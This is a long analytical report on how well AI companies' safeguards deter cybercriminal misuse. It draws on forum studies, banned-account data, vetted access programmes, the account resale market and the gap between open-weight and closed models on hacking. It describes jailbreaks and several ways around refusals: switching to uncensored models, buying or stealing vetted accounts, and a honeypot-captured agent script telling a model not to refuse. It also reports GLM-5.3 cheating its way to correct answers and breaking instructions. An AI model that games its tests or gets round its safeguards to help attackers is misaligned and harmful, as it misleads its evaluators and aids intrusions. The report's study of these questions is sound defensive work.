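The largest study, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), draws on an archive at Cambridge of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. A search for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt" found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 2025. Two researchers read and coded 3,203 of them, and one also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

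A language model picked 2,603 of the 3,203 threads as relevant to AI-assisted coding or hacking. The researchers drew the other 600 at random, half of them spread across topics. The random threads were essential because the model's picks were mostly long discussions of AI coding, which on their own would have given a misleading picture of what forum users were doing.

From 2023, developers advertised chatbots made for crime, such as WormGPT. They usually described these as models with the restrictions removed, sometimes retrained on hacking material. Forum users discussed them often, but mostly to ask for free access or speculate about the future. Those who tried the chatbots often reported that the code they produced didn't work unless an expert guided them. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had learned to hack with these products or built working tools with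 them. People who appeared to be the developers of one product admitted anybody could get the same results, or better, from ChatGPT with a well-known trick.

Interest in these chatbots faded from early 2024 because they were poor products. Their decline wasn't a success for safeguards, since they were sold as having none, but it left people whom the mainstream models had turned away with one fewer possible substitute.

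Forum users turned to discussing jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Early on, they found plenty that worked. After late 2024, they complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week or even a few days. Many said that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was less strict than the American ones. Others began sharing old jailbreaks for open-weight models that run offline. Those jailbreaks keep working because the downloaded model never changes, but these models were generally much weaker and slower, and needed powerful hardware.

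Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards can't deter motivated attackers but do make misusing AI difficult and expensive enough to keep novices from doing it on a large scale. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the study of attack-for-hire websites, and they compare the results. In both cases, measures that were fairly easy to get around still made crime more expensive and harder to expand.

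The complaints about jailbreaks support this conclusion, but novices may have had little to gain from AI. The same study found that beginners already had ready-made scripts, often free, which suited them better than code they had to work to get from a chatbot. Many had also joined the forums as much for company as for knowledge. If AI was of little use to them, the safeguards prevented less harm than the frustration on the forums suggests.

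A fall in discussion is also hard to interpret. Talk of using AI to write articles for spam websites peaked early and then declined. Hughes and colleagues suggest this was because the technique had begun to work and people no longer needed to exchange advice. They attribute the decline in talk of criminal chatbots to disappointment. Both explanations are plausible, because users of the article-writing tools reported successes and users of the criminal chatbots complained about them. But a researcher could not have distinguished success from disappointment by counting threads alone.

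Anyone can join the forums in the archive, so the study misses invitation-only groups, organised gangs and governments. The researchers answer that if AI had transformed hacking, somebody on the forums would be selling the tools or publishing guides. That is a fair argument about methods that spread by sale, but it is weaker for a group that has found a profitable method and wants to keep it secret.

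### Claude and ordinary coding

The researchers later extended their data to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. They had used a language model to select 548 of these, so the new sample is more exposed to the bias they had found in the first one.

From January 2026, forum users adopted Claude for coding in large numbers, at about the same time as legitimate software companies did. They overwhelmingly used it for the routine programming that an illegal business needs, not for malicious code. A fraudster's website, for instance, needs a working menu and a database. His request for help with them looks the same as an honest shopkeeper's, so the model would not refuse it and no filter would flag it. Users were still looking for jailbreaks too, but the ones they shared had become more elaborate.

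Few of these people seem to have become rich by using Claude. Newcomers complained that they couldn't produce anything useful without expertise. Others said they had finished a project but couldn't make money from it. Some discussed taking low-paid manual work to supplement their income from fraud. Hughes and colleagues describe AI help with coding as a new baseline that gives nobody much of an advantage because everybody has it.

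A misuser whose requests are blocked can keep his account and ask only for help that looks innocent, such as ordinary coding. The earlier formula for net harm left out this outcome. In October 2025, OpenAI described a similar case in which ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's openly malicious requests but helped him with pieces of code that also have legitimate uses. He probably put them together elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that this help gave him abilities he couldn't have got from public sources.

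In the invented example of 100 misusers, 50 gave up and total harm fell from 1,000 units to 380. If 20 of those 50 had instead stayed and done half as much harm as before, they would have added 100 units, and total harm would have fallen by 52% instead of 62%. The company would probably not notice the added harm, because nothing in the requests would look wrong.

OpenAI says it tries to catch such people by looking for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single exchanges. But a ban barely hinders someone who needs only routine code, since many other models can write it.

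### From jailbreaks to open-weight models

Hughes and colleagues describe offline models as a fallback with obvious drawbacks. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, published in June 2026, describes a more lasting shift to these models. ReliaQuest sells security services, so it benefits if the threat appears serious, and it doesn't say how many forums or posts it reviewed.

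According to ReliaQuest, criminals increasingly prefer uncensored open-weight models because they behave predictably, keep requests private and don't depend on a company that might cut off their access. Some forums have threads that rank these models. Users used to ask how to get around a model's restrictions, but now they more often ask which model has the fewest. One Russian-language poster complained that the censorship of GPT models grew with every update and that they had long been unusable.

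The models these users choose, such as versions of Qwen and Mistral, are less capable than the leading ones. ReliaQuest therefore argues that even imperfect safeguards are worth having, because they push criminals towards tools that produce less effective attacks.

This argument works only for tasks that need a better model. ReliaQuest itself observes that some criminals want the least restrictive model that is cheap and good enough, rather than the smartest one. A scammer who only needs translation may lose nothing by switching. ReliaQuest doesn't compare attacks made with the two kinds of model, so its evidence shows which tools criminals prefer but not how much damage they do with them.

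Some criminals still want the leading models. ReliaQuest found forum users trying to buy accounts meant for vetted security professionals, and *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that attackers have been stealing access to paid AI services. They would have little reason to do this if free models met all their needs.

Sellers still advertise chatbots made for crime. *AI in the underground*, a forum review by the security company Sophos, describes Apex AI, a tool for hacking and card fraud that a seller announced in April 2026. Sophos did not check whether it worked. ReliaQuest found a copy of WormGPT on sale for $15 or $50 a month. But both companies say the trade mostly involves access to mainstream models or the use of existing ones, which fits the Cambridge findings. The three reviews may have covered some of the same forums, so their agreement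 is weaker evidence than if their sources were separate.

### Logs from criminals' own computers

In 2026, Cisco's security research group, Talos, collected logs that malicious users of coding assistants had failed to protect. Assistants such as Claude Code store these logs of the user's requests on the user's computer. Talos found that safeguards gave little protection on any of the platforms, and that most of these users got the model to comply without any sophisticated technique.

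One of them, a Spanish speaker, was looking for weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. He spent a long time trying to get past his model's objections, then switched to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, his AI agent copied an app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets.

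Few other cases have evidence of a refusal, a switch to a substitute and the harm that followed. The substitute was good enough for what he wanted, so the refusal delayed him somewhat and may have prevented no harm.

Another user, who knew little about programming and seemed to control almost 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, wanted software to flood websites with traffic. The model built the basic tool before it began refusing his requests. Its repeated refusals to improve the tool hampered him but came too late to stop him.

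The forum studies probably make safeguards look stronger than they are, because people often post when something doesn't work. The Talos logs probably have the opposite bias. They come from people who found AI useful enough to keep working with it, and someone who gave up after two refusals would leave little for Talos to find. The kind of work also matters, because a request that could be legitimate security testing is harder to refuse than one that is plainly criminal. Talos says the main difficulty is supporting such testing without helping attackers.

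Talos and the Cambridge researchers agree that how much criminals gain from AI depends on their skill. Talos saw novices build malicious tools that worked but did little and were hard to improve, while experts used AI to build far more effective ones. Safeguards may therefore hinder novices more than experts, even though novices would have gained less from the model.

### Accounts that Anthropic banned

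AI companies can see what misusers ask for, not just what they say about it to each other. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose these from the larger set of accounts banned for such activity because they had enough detail to classify what the users were doing.

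They gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and how much damage was or could have been done. The share of users who scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. About 80% of all the users had misused Claude Code, an agent that can run commands as well as write them.

Guru and colleagues think that AI is helping attackers with increasingly serious operations, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in the share of caught users rated medium risk or higher. Safeguards could also produce the same figures by driving away low-risk users, even if the remaining users became no more dangerous. Suppose Anthropic caught 100 users in the first half of the year, 33 of them medium risk or higher. If 41 of the 67 low-risk users then gave up or went elsewhere,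 and everyone else carried on, 33 of the remaining 59 would be medium risk or higher, which is 56%.

There is some evidence against that explanation. Guru and colleagues say the number of malicious users is growing, and they saw more requests for help with operating inside networks the attacker had already entered. But the number of accounts a company catches also depends on how well it searches for them, and the risk score measures how worrying a case is, not how much harm followed.

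The accounts also seem to contradict the forum study. Of the 832 users, 560 (67%) had sought help developing malware, but Hughes and colleagues found little sign that AI was useful for that. The findings differ partly because Anthropic selected people it had banned for cyber misuse, while the forum study covered anyone who mentioned AI, including hobbyists and spammers. Seeking help also doesn't mean that someone ended up with working malware. And the people who were succeeding may not have wanted to discuss it in public.

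By the time the analysis appeared in June 2026, Anthropic had put filters on its most capable models to block requests for things like ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay). It had also begun routing requests that could serve either attack or defence through a programme that verifies security professionals. Guru and colleagues don't compare misuse before and after these changes, or report what the 832 users did after losing their accounts.

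### Misusers with several models

Banned users are occasionally found using another company's model. In 2024 OpenAI shut down an influence operation it called "A2Z". The following year Anthropic exposed an operation that had been using Claude, and OpenAI linked it to the same people. They probably moved to Claude after the ban, though they may have been using both companies' models all along. OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published the details.

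OpenAI has since noted that people who misuse AI may use different models at different stages of their work. This is not necessarily displacement, but criminals who already know how to use several models can replace any one of them more easily, because they don't have to learn a substitute first.

Criminals don't always switch to another model when one is available. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that produced social media posts against American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, so the users had to hide where they were. They did this even though they could have used Chinese open-weight models, which other Chinese influence operations already relied on. OpenAI couldn't tell why they preferred ChatGPT. They may have found it better at writing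 like an American, or been used to it. Their posts attracted little or no attention.

Criminals have also found serious uses for models that the reporting company doesn't control. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned to attack many systems at once through a flaw in a popular administration tool that its makers didn't know about. The flaw let someone who already had a password skip the second login check. Google is highly confident that an AI model helped the criminals find and exploit the flaw, but doesn't believe they used its own model, Gemini. Google told the tool's makers about the flaw, which may have stopped the attack.

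Google doesn't name the model the criminals used or report that another model had refused to help them. The case therefore isn't evidence of displacement, but it shows the limits of a company's own records, because Google would have missed one of the most serious plans it found that spring if it had looked only at what people asked Gemini.

### Refusals or external safeguards?

These sources seldom show which kind of safeguard made the difference. Hughes and colleagues write about "guardrails", which can mean a model's training, the filters around it or both. When a jailbreak stops working after three days, the company may have changed the model, updated a filter or closed the accounts that were using it, and the user may see the same failure in each case.

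Offline models are trained to refuse some requests but have no external safeguards. Forum users report that jailbreaks keep working on these models but fail within days on the leading online ones. The difference probably comes largely from what companies do after release, such as updating their filters. But companies also replace their models, and the leading developers may have trained theirs to refuse more reliably in the first place, so the comparison can't establish that external safeguards cause the difference.

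Some complaints clearly concern external safeguards. Forum users said they ran into usage limits, and asked how to return after a ban. ReliaQuest found that one attraction of a local model was that no provider could end the session. These complaints show that external safeguards get in people's way, but they don't show how many of them then give up.

The individual cases include both bans and refusals. The A2Z group apparently moved to Claude after a ban. A refusal led the Telegram hacker to use an uncensored model, and the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi apparently went ahead without ChatGPT after another refusal. These cases don't show that refusals displace more misuse than bans do, because researchers are least likely to see the moves that bans cause. A company can no longer observe a user it has banned, whereas OpenAI learned of the Takaichi campaign because the user still had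 his account.

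## Do rate limits, bans and access tiers keep misusers out, or create a trade in accounts?

A banned user who can't open another account can try to buy or steal one. Criminals trade in AI accounts, including some that supposedly belong to vetted security professionals. Bans and limits can still deter low-value misuse, because the cost of replacing an account can make it unprofitable. But that cost does little to stop someone who expects to make thousands of dollars from one account.

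### Access tiers for security work

Anthropic and OpenAI both loosen some safeguards for security professionals they have vetted. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak Trusted Access, has two. The table shows both programmes as of early December 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming that a flaw is real | Identity or business check, account security |
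| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences, and tools for them | Also proof of expertise, staff background checks, company-controlled devices |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Also an in-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adult individuals | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some models | For individuals, an identity check and a physical security key |
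| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Advanced authorised testing, with fewer refusals on the newest models | Review of the organisation |

Programmers who only want to review their own code or fix known flaws don't need to join either programme. The tiers are for people whose legitimate work repeatedly triggers the safeguards.

An individual applying to Anthropic needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A firm that wants Red Team Access needs a recognised accreditation or similar proof in its own name. A smaller firm without one can qualify if it registered at least a year ago, employs at least two certified testers, publishes information about its services and can document recent work. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions.

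For individuals, OpenAI also requires a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves the user's identity at login and holds a secret code that can't be copied. Paying doesn't guarantee approval. Even after approval, the safeguards don't loosen automatically. An organisation's administrator has to enable access, and on the newer models the user must also turn it on for the request.

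Approved users still face restrictions. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in every tier. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards in place when Daybreak Blue users work with GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model. Even organisations in Daybreak Red need separate approval to use its specialised GPT-6 Cyber model.

Anthropic says it may narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Individual OpenAI users who turn off the required login protection can lose their approval, and then have to repeat the identity check. OpenAI forbids users from sharing or reselling access, and Anthropic can remove an organisation that uses its access to serve customers without permission.

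### Access tiers for biology

The biology programmes mostly vet institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their identity and show that they may act for their organisation and that the research fits its mission. The organisation must guard against misuse by its own staff, for example by regularly reviewing who has access and naming someone to watch for insider threats. It must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend or end its access without a refund.

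OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have contracts with the company. It gives them more detailed answers on subjects that could help medicine or weapons development, but still blocks answers associated with weapons. OpenAI also reviews organisations before letting their software connect to GPT-Rosalind, a model built for biological research.

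According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted life scientists can apply for the company's most capable model through a separate verification programme. Approval for security work doesn't loosen the biology safeguards, so someone who buys a security tester's account gets no extra help with pathogens.

### Why give defenders more than the public?

Access tiers are meant to give defenders a dangerous capability before attackers get it. If an AI company withheld the capability from everyone, attackers might later get something similar by downloading an open-weight model or stealing a better one, and defenders who had obeyed the rules would then be at a disadvantage.

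On this argument, access should narrow as tools become more dangerous. Everyone can have a tool that spots badly configured servers, but only vetted testers should get one that writes working attacks. Companies should also favour defenders whose work protects other people, such as the maintainers of a widely used program, who can protect everyone who installs their next update.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes an attempt to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 the company gave its strongest model to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers got comparable models. Such a head start helps only if the defenders use it, and it shrinks as other developers catch up.

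Defenders don't always need direct access to a model. Anthropic argues that the risk is much lower when users can't give the model instructions and receive only a finished output, such as a security alert or a suggested fix. Its partners are building Mythos 5 into security tools that work this way. Someone who stole a customer's account for such a tool would find little in it to help them attack anyone else.

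Direct access is more attractive to misusers. As with version 5, the restricted Claude Mythos 5.2 differs from the public Fable 5.2 only in its safeguards. A misuser who buys a vetted account is therefore paying mostly for looser safeguards, and the price is a rough indication of how much the public model's safeguards hinder misuse.

### Accounts for sale

One forum user in ReliaQuest's June 2026 review argued a vetted account with OpenAI or Anthropic was the only stable option. He said a newer public model was smarter, but its restrictions made it useless to people like him. Several other users asked how to get such an account, and one claimed to have already paid someone $500.

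A seller then advertised vetted accounts for $140 and gradually raised the price to $600, citing high demand. ReliaQuest could not confirm that the accounts were real, so the adverts are good evidence that some criminals want vetted accounts but weak evidence that they can get them.

The programmes have also changed since then. OpenAI gave its existing individual users until 1 October to add a physical security key, and Anthropic introduced its three tiers that month. A seller who could supply a working account in June might not be able to now.

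The trade in ordinary accounts is larger and older. Hughes and colleagues found an active market in resold chatbot accounts. Many of the forum users who hit usage limits were looking for cheap premium accounts, and requests for help after a ban resembled earlier requests about social media accounts.

Rate limits, like bans, can therefore feed the trade in accounts, but some buyers aren't blocked misusers and just want a discount. The seller of vetted accounts also offered keys, the codes that let software use a model, at 80% below the official price. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), by Rapid7, another security company, notes that every widely used and valuable technology eventually attracts a market in stolen accounts. Part of the trade is probably not displacement, because it would exist even if AI companies banned nobody.

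Buyers often get cheated. In the first half of 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in obvious scams, mostly by people pretending to resell access to Claude or upgrades to its more expensive plans. Rapid7 describes the wider market in criminal AI services as unstable, with prices changing as services close, cheat their customers or return under new names. The number of adverts is therefore a poor guide to how many working accounts are sold.

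### Stealing access

Some criminals take over models that other people pay for. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. In the summer of 2026, attackers sent it the full instructions for an AI agent. They told the agent to look for new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency-mining software, working for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The decoy recorded the instructions but didn't carry them out.

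The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses. Most came from people or programs looking for usable models, trying stolen keys or searching for files that might contain passwords. The requests show that the search is extensive, but not how many attackers there are, since one group can use many addresses, or how often they find a model they can use.

Stealing access protects the thief from bans, because the provider sees the owner's account and may close that instead. The owner also pays for the computing. Rapid7 adds that a company's AI account may contain source code, legal drafts and customer data, which the thief can then read. If a ban drives a misuser to steal an account, he harms another victim before he begins the crime he wanted the model for, which would be malign displacement. But stealing access also saves money, so many thieves might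 do it even if nobody had banned them.

Someone who steals an ordinary account still faces the same model and filters as its owner, which is why the attackers' instructions included a long attempt to persuade a commercial model not to refuse. But a model on a company's own server may have no filters. Theft therefore weakens bans and identity checks most, and refusals matter more when somebody gets past them.

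### What a ban costs the misuser

A ban or a limit works as a deterrent when it makes each misuse cost more than it earns. The earlier inequality for switching to a substitute applies here too, with the price of an account, *C*, as the one-off cost. If the account lasts *T* days before the company closes it, allows *q* misuses a day, and each misuse earns *v* more than the best alternative would, buying it pays only when

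*v* > *C*/(*qT*)

The right-hand side is the cost of the account spread over everything the misuser does with it. Faster bans (lower *T*), rate limits (lower *q*) and identity checks (higher *C*) all make each misuse more expensive.

Two hypothetical misusers could each buy the same $600 account and would lose it after ten days. The price is real, but the other numbers are invented. A spammer sends 2,000 messages a day and makes one cent on each. An intruder breaks into company networks and would earn an extra $2,000 a day with the account.

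| | Spammer | Intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Extra earnings per day | $20 | $2,000 |
| Extra earnings before the ban | $200 | $20,000 |
| Profit after paying $600 | −$400 | $19,400 |
| How soon a ban must come to remove the profit | Within 30 days | Within about 7 hours |

The ban easily deters the spammer but hardly affects the intruder. Small changes in price matter a great deal to the spammer. At $140, the lowest price in the adverts that ReliaQuest saw, he would make a $60 profit. If the company then halved the number of messages he could send, he would earn only $100 before the ban and lose money again. The intruder may need only a few dozen good answers a day, so he might never reach the limit.

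A spammer has little use for a security professional's account, since he can write his messages with an ordinary one. If an ordinary account cost $20 and earned him $20 a day, the AI company could remove his profit only by closing the account within a day or making new ones harder to get.

Dishonest sellers raise the cost further. If half of all sellers take the money and deliver nothing, a buyer has to pay twice on average to get a working account, which raises its cost from $600 to $1,200. This discourages people with small budgets, but the intruder would still make $18,800. He could also afford to keep a spare account in case the company banned him halfway through a job.

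As in the drug markets, the people who give up may account for little of the total. If there were 95 of these spammers and five intruders, deterring every spammer would remove 95% of the misusers but only 16% of the group's daily earnings ($1,900 of $11,900). Their victims' losses might be divided differently. Some misusers don't want money. Someone who wants to shut down a hospital out of malice won't weigh the price of an account against what he could earn, so he will be deterred only if he can't afford an account or can't find one.

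The effect of a ban also depends on how good the substitute is. Suppose the intruder could earn $1,900 a day with a free model on his own computer, and the account would add only $100 a day. Over ten days the account would add $1,000, so he would still pay $600 for it. If the company banned him after five days, the account would add only $500 and he wouldn't buy it. But the faster ban would achieve little, because he would do almost as much damage with the free model. Bans can price people out most easily when a good substitute is available, which is also when they prevent the least harm.

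Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what criminals charge to make fake nude images of real people, as a rough measure of how well safeguards prevent it. Researchers could track account prices for the same purpose, but a price may rise either because companies have made accounts scarcer or because more criminals want them. The seller ReliaQuest found gave the second explanation, but if he had no accounts to sell, his prices reflect only what he thought buyers might pay.

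### Can companies trace a resold account?

Vetting makes selling an account riskier, because the company knows who applied for it. If the buyer uses the account for a crime, the company can report the applicant and withdraw their access. Anthropic normally requires members of its programme to let it keep records of their use, partly to detect bad actors.

A genuine professional who sold his account would therefore risk his career. Suppose he would lose $50,000 in work if the company caught him, and he thinks there is a 5% chance of that. His expected loss is $2,500, about four times the highest price ReliaQuest saw. So if the $600 accounts were real, the sellers probably weren't professionals selling accounts in their own names. They may have stolen the accounts or obtained them with false identities, in which case the company's records would lead to a victim or an invented person. Rapid7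 found criminals advertising faked faces and documents for passing remote identity checks.

The companies' newer rules make stolen accounts harder to use. A stolen password isn't enough to log in to an OpenAI account that requires a physical key. In Anthropic's Defense Access tier, the keys that software uses expire within seven days, and the tier will stop accepting long-lived keys on 15 December 2026.

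Insiders are a harder problem, as the bribed and threatened officials at the port of Rotterdam showed. An employee at a large testing firm can use the firm's access without passing his own identity check, and his requests may look like his colleagues' work. This is presumably why the higher tiers require background checks and company devices. Tracing him also depends on records, but Anthropic lets some organisations use the programme without storing their conversations.

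Even when tracing works, it usually begins after somebody has misused the account. It can therefore stop a fraudster from running many more scams, but it is much less useful against someone who needs the account only once.

### Privacy and small defenders

Vetting reduces honest users' privacy. Anthropic keeps conversations with Mythos models for 30 days by default, and its staff may read those that automatic checks flag. A security researcher's conversations can describe unfixed flaws, so attackers would have good reason to want those records.

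Some defenders can't get access however much information they provide. A skilled researcher who works alone can't apply for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red, and a testing firm that opened six months ago may lack the proof Anthropic wants. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These precautions may be sensible, but they exclude people for reasons unrelated to anything they have done.

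Companies also make mistakes. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after finding a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to apply again, but didn't promise to restore their access. An honest researcher who loses an account has to wait for the company's decision, while a criminal can budget for another one.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that AI companies help decide which defenders get the most advanced capabilities. This lets them influence competition between security firms, since a firm without access may struggle to match one that has it.

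Restricting access could even push attacks onto smaller organisations. If large companies use restricted models to strengthen their defences, attackers may turn to organisations that couldn't get access, much as burglars in one study turned from marked homes to businesses. But the benefits of restricted models can also spread to those organisations. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for work on open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. A small hospital that could never qualify for Red Team Access is still safer when a vetted team finds and fixes a flaw in the software the hospital runs.

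## How much do open-weight models undo, and whom does restriction delay?

A misuser who can't keep an account with an AI company, or buy somebody else's, can still download an open-weight model. No company can ban him from using it, so the company's safeguards hinder him only as much as having to switch does. In cybersecurity, where most of the measurements come from, the best open-weight models have recently matched what closed models could do about four to seven months earlier.

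A delay of a few months affects people differently. A government hacking team may have other ways to get a comparable model, while a teenager who wants to knock a website offline may never look for one. The delay also holds up people who want to use the model to protect their own systems.

Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that what matters is an open model's "marginal risk", the risk it adds to that of its substitutes. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds on this idea. A safeguard can be valued the same way, by how much less harm a blocked misuser does with the next best model. In the earlier formula for net harm, that is the difference between *r* and 1.

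### The gap on hacking tasks

In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. For each, the testers looked for a closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between the two releases.

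The first test had 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually require ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, before it stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking. The headline gap of four to seven months therefore describes GLM-5.2, and V4-Pro was further behind on this longer attack.

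In similar tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months. An American government assessment agrees with part of the newer result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also put the model's hacking ability level with Opus 4.6. (CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's American counterpart.)

The open models' safeguards barely hindered the testers. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but it usually complied after a few more attempts. The open models were also cheaper to run than Opus. At advertised prices, a full-length run of the network attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so 71 runs with V4-Pro cost about as much as one with Opus.

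Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that a criminal who tries thousands of targets needs only a few successes to make a profit. Such a criminal may do better with a model that succeeds half as often at a hundredth of the price. But more attempts won't help if the model can't do the task at all.

AISI's simulated networks had no defenders watching them and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results probably overstate how far both open and closed models would get against a well-run company. The testers also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, which probably makes the gap look slightly wider than it is.

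### Kimi K3 and the jump in April

Another Chinese model, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI, came out in July with 2.8 trillion parameters. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by British and American government institutes, found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. One test used 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. The model had to turn each flaw into an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack someone.

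| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for writing exploits | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Exploits that let the attacker run any code | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The American models' score for writing exploits comes from *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The second row probably matters most to an attacker, because he takes over the target by running any code he likes on it. In the first row, models get some credit for partial progress, which may be of no use to an attacker.

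These results can fit a gap of only four to seven months because the closed models had improved suddenly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. GLM-5.2 could be only four months behind and still be no better than the closed models from before that jump. A misuser who had to switch models in July therefore lost far more hacking ability than one who had to switch in March, even if the gap in months was the same.

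Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. If Kimi K3's rate held, an attacker with ten similar targets would have about a 65% chance of taking over at least one. Repeated attempts would have helped little with exploits, since the model failed on all 41 flaws.

The comparison also overstates how useful the closed American models are for crime. The testers switched off these models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. A misuser must therefore choose between a strong model that may block him and a weaker one that probably won't. For tasks the filters reliably catch, the weaker model may already be the better tool, which would explain why some forum users preferred it.

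### Later tests

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company trained the model specifically to find security flaws and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. Selected security firms got access first.

Anthropic then tested the model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) and found that it could build complete exploits by itself, which Mythos Preview had been the first model to do. Simple tricks bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, depending on the trick, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a rival product and chose the tricks, so the comparison may be somewhat too favourable to Claude. However, AISI, which had no commercial interest, also found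 that recent open-weight models had weak safeguards.

It is less clear how close GLM-5.3 came to the best closed models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would be early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Both findings can be right, because a model may be able to build a complete exploit but do so much less often than the best closed models. Cheating can also distort the scores. Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular saw the model succeed at multi-stage attacks but break its instructions in other tests.

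Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, closed much of the gap that had opened in April. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, which had stronger security than the old ones. Neither model completed the hardest network.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, but only to vetted defenders. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. On this evidence, this restriction kept that level of hacking ability from the public for about five months.

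The table lists the main estimates of the gap. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus Research's estimate, based on 291 hacking tasks. The last two rows concern general ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, averaged the gap over the first months of 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) tracks it model by model from 2024 to 2026. The last row gives figures for two models on 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo.

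| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, tests during 2025 | Hacking, several models | 6–10 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Hacking, open models in general | 5.7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, latest tests | Hacking, Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months |
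| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo | 93 and 177 days |

The estimates of the gap use different tasks and different models, so the small differences between them mean little. All of them are well under a year. AISI most recently concluded that the gap has "broadly held" since July, and the estimates don't show that it is still shrinking. AISI also warns against applying its results beyond hacking.

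### A delay, not a wall

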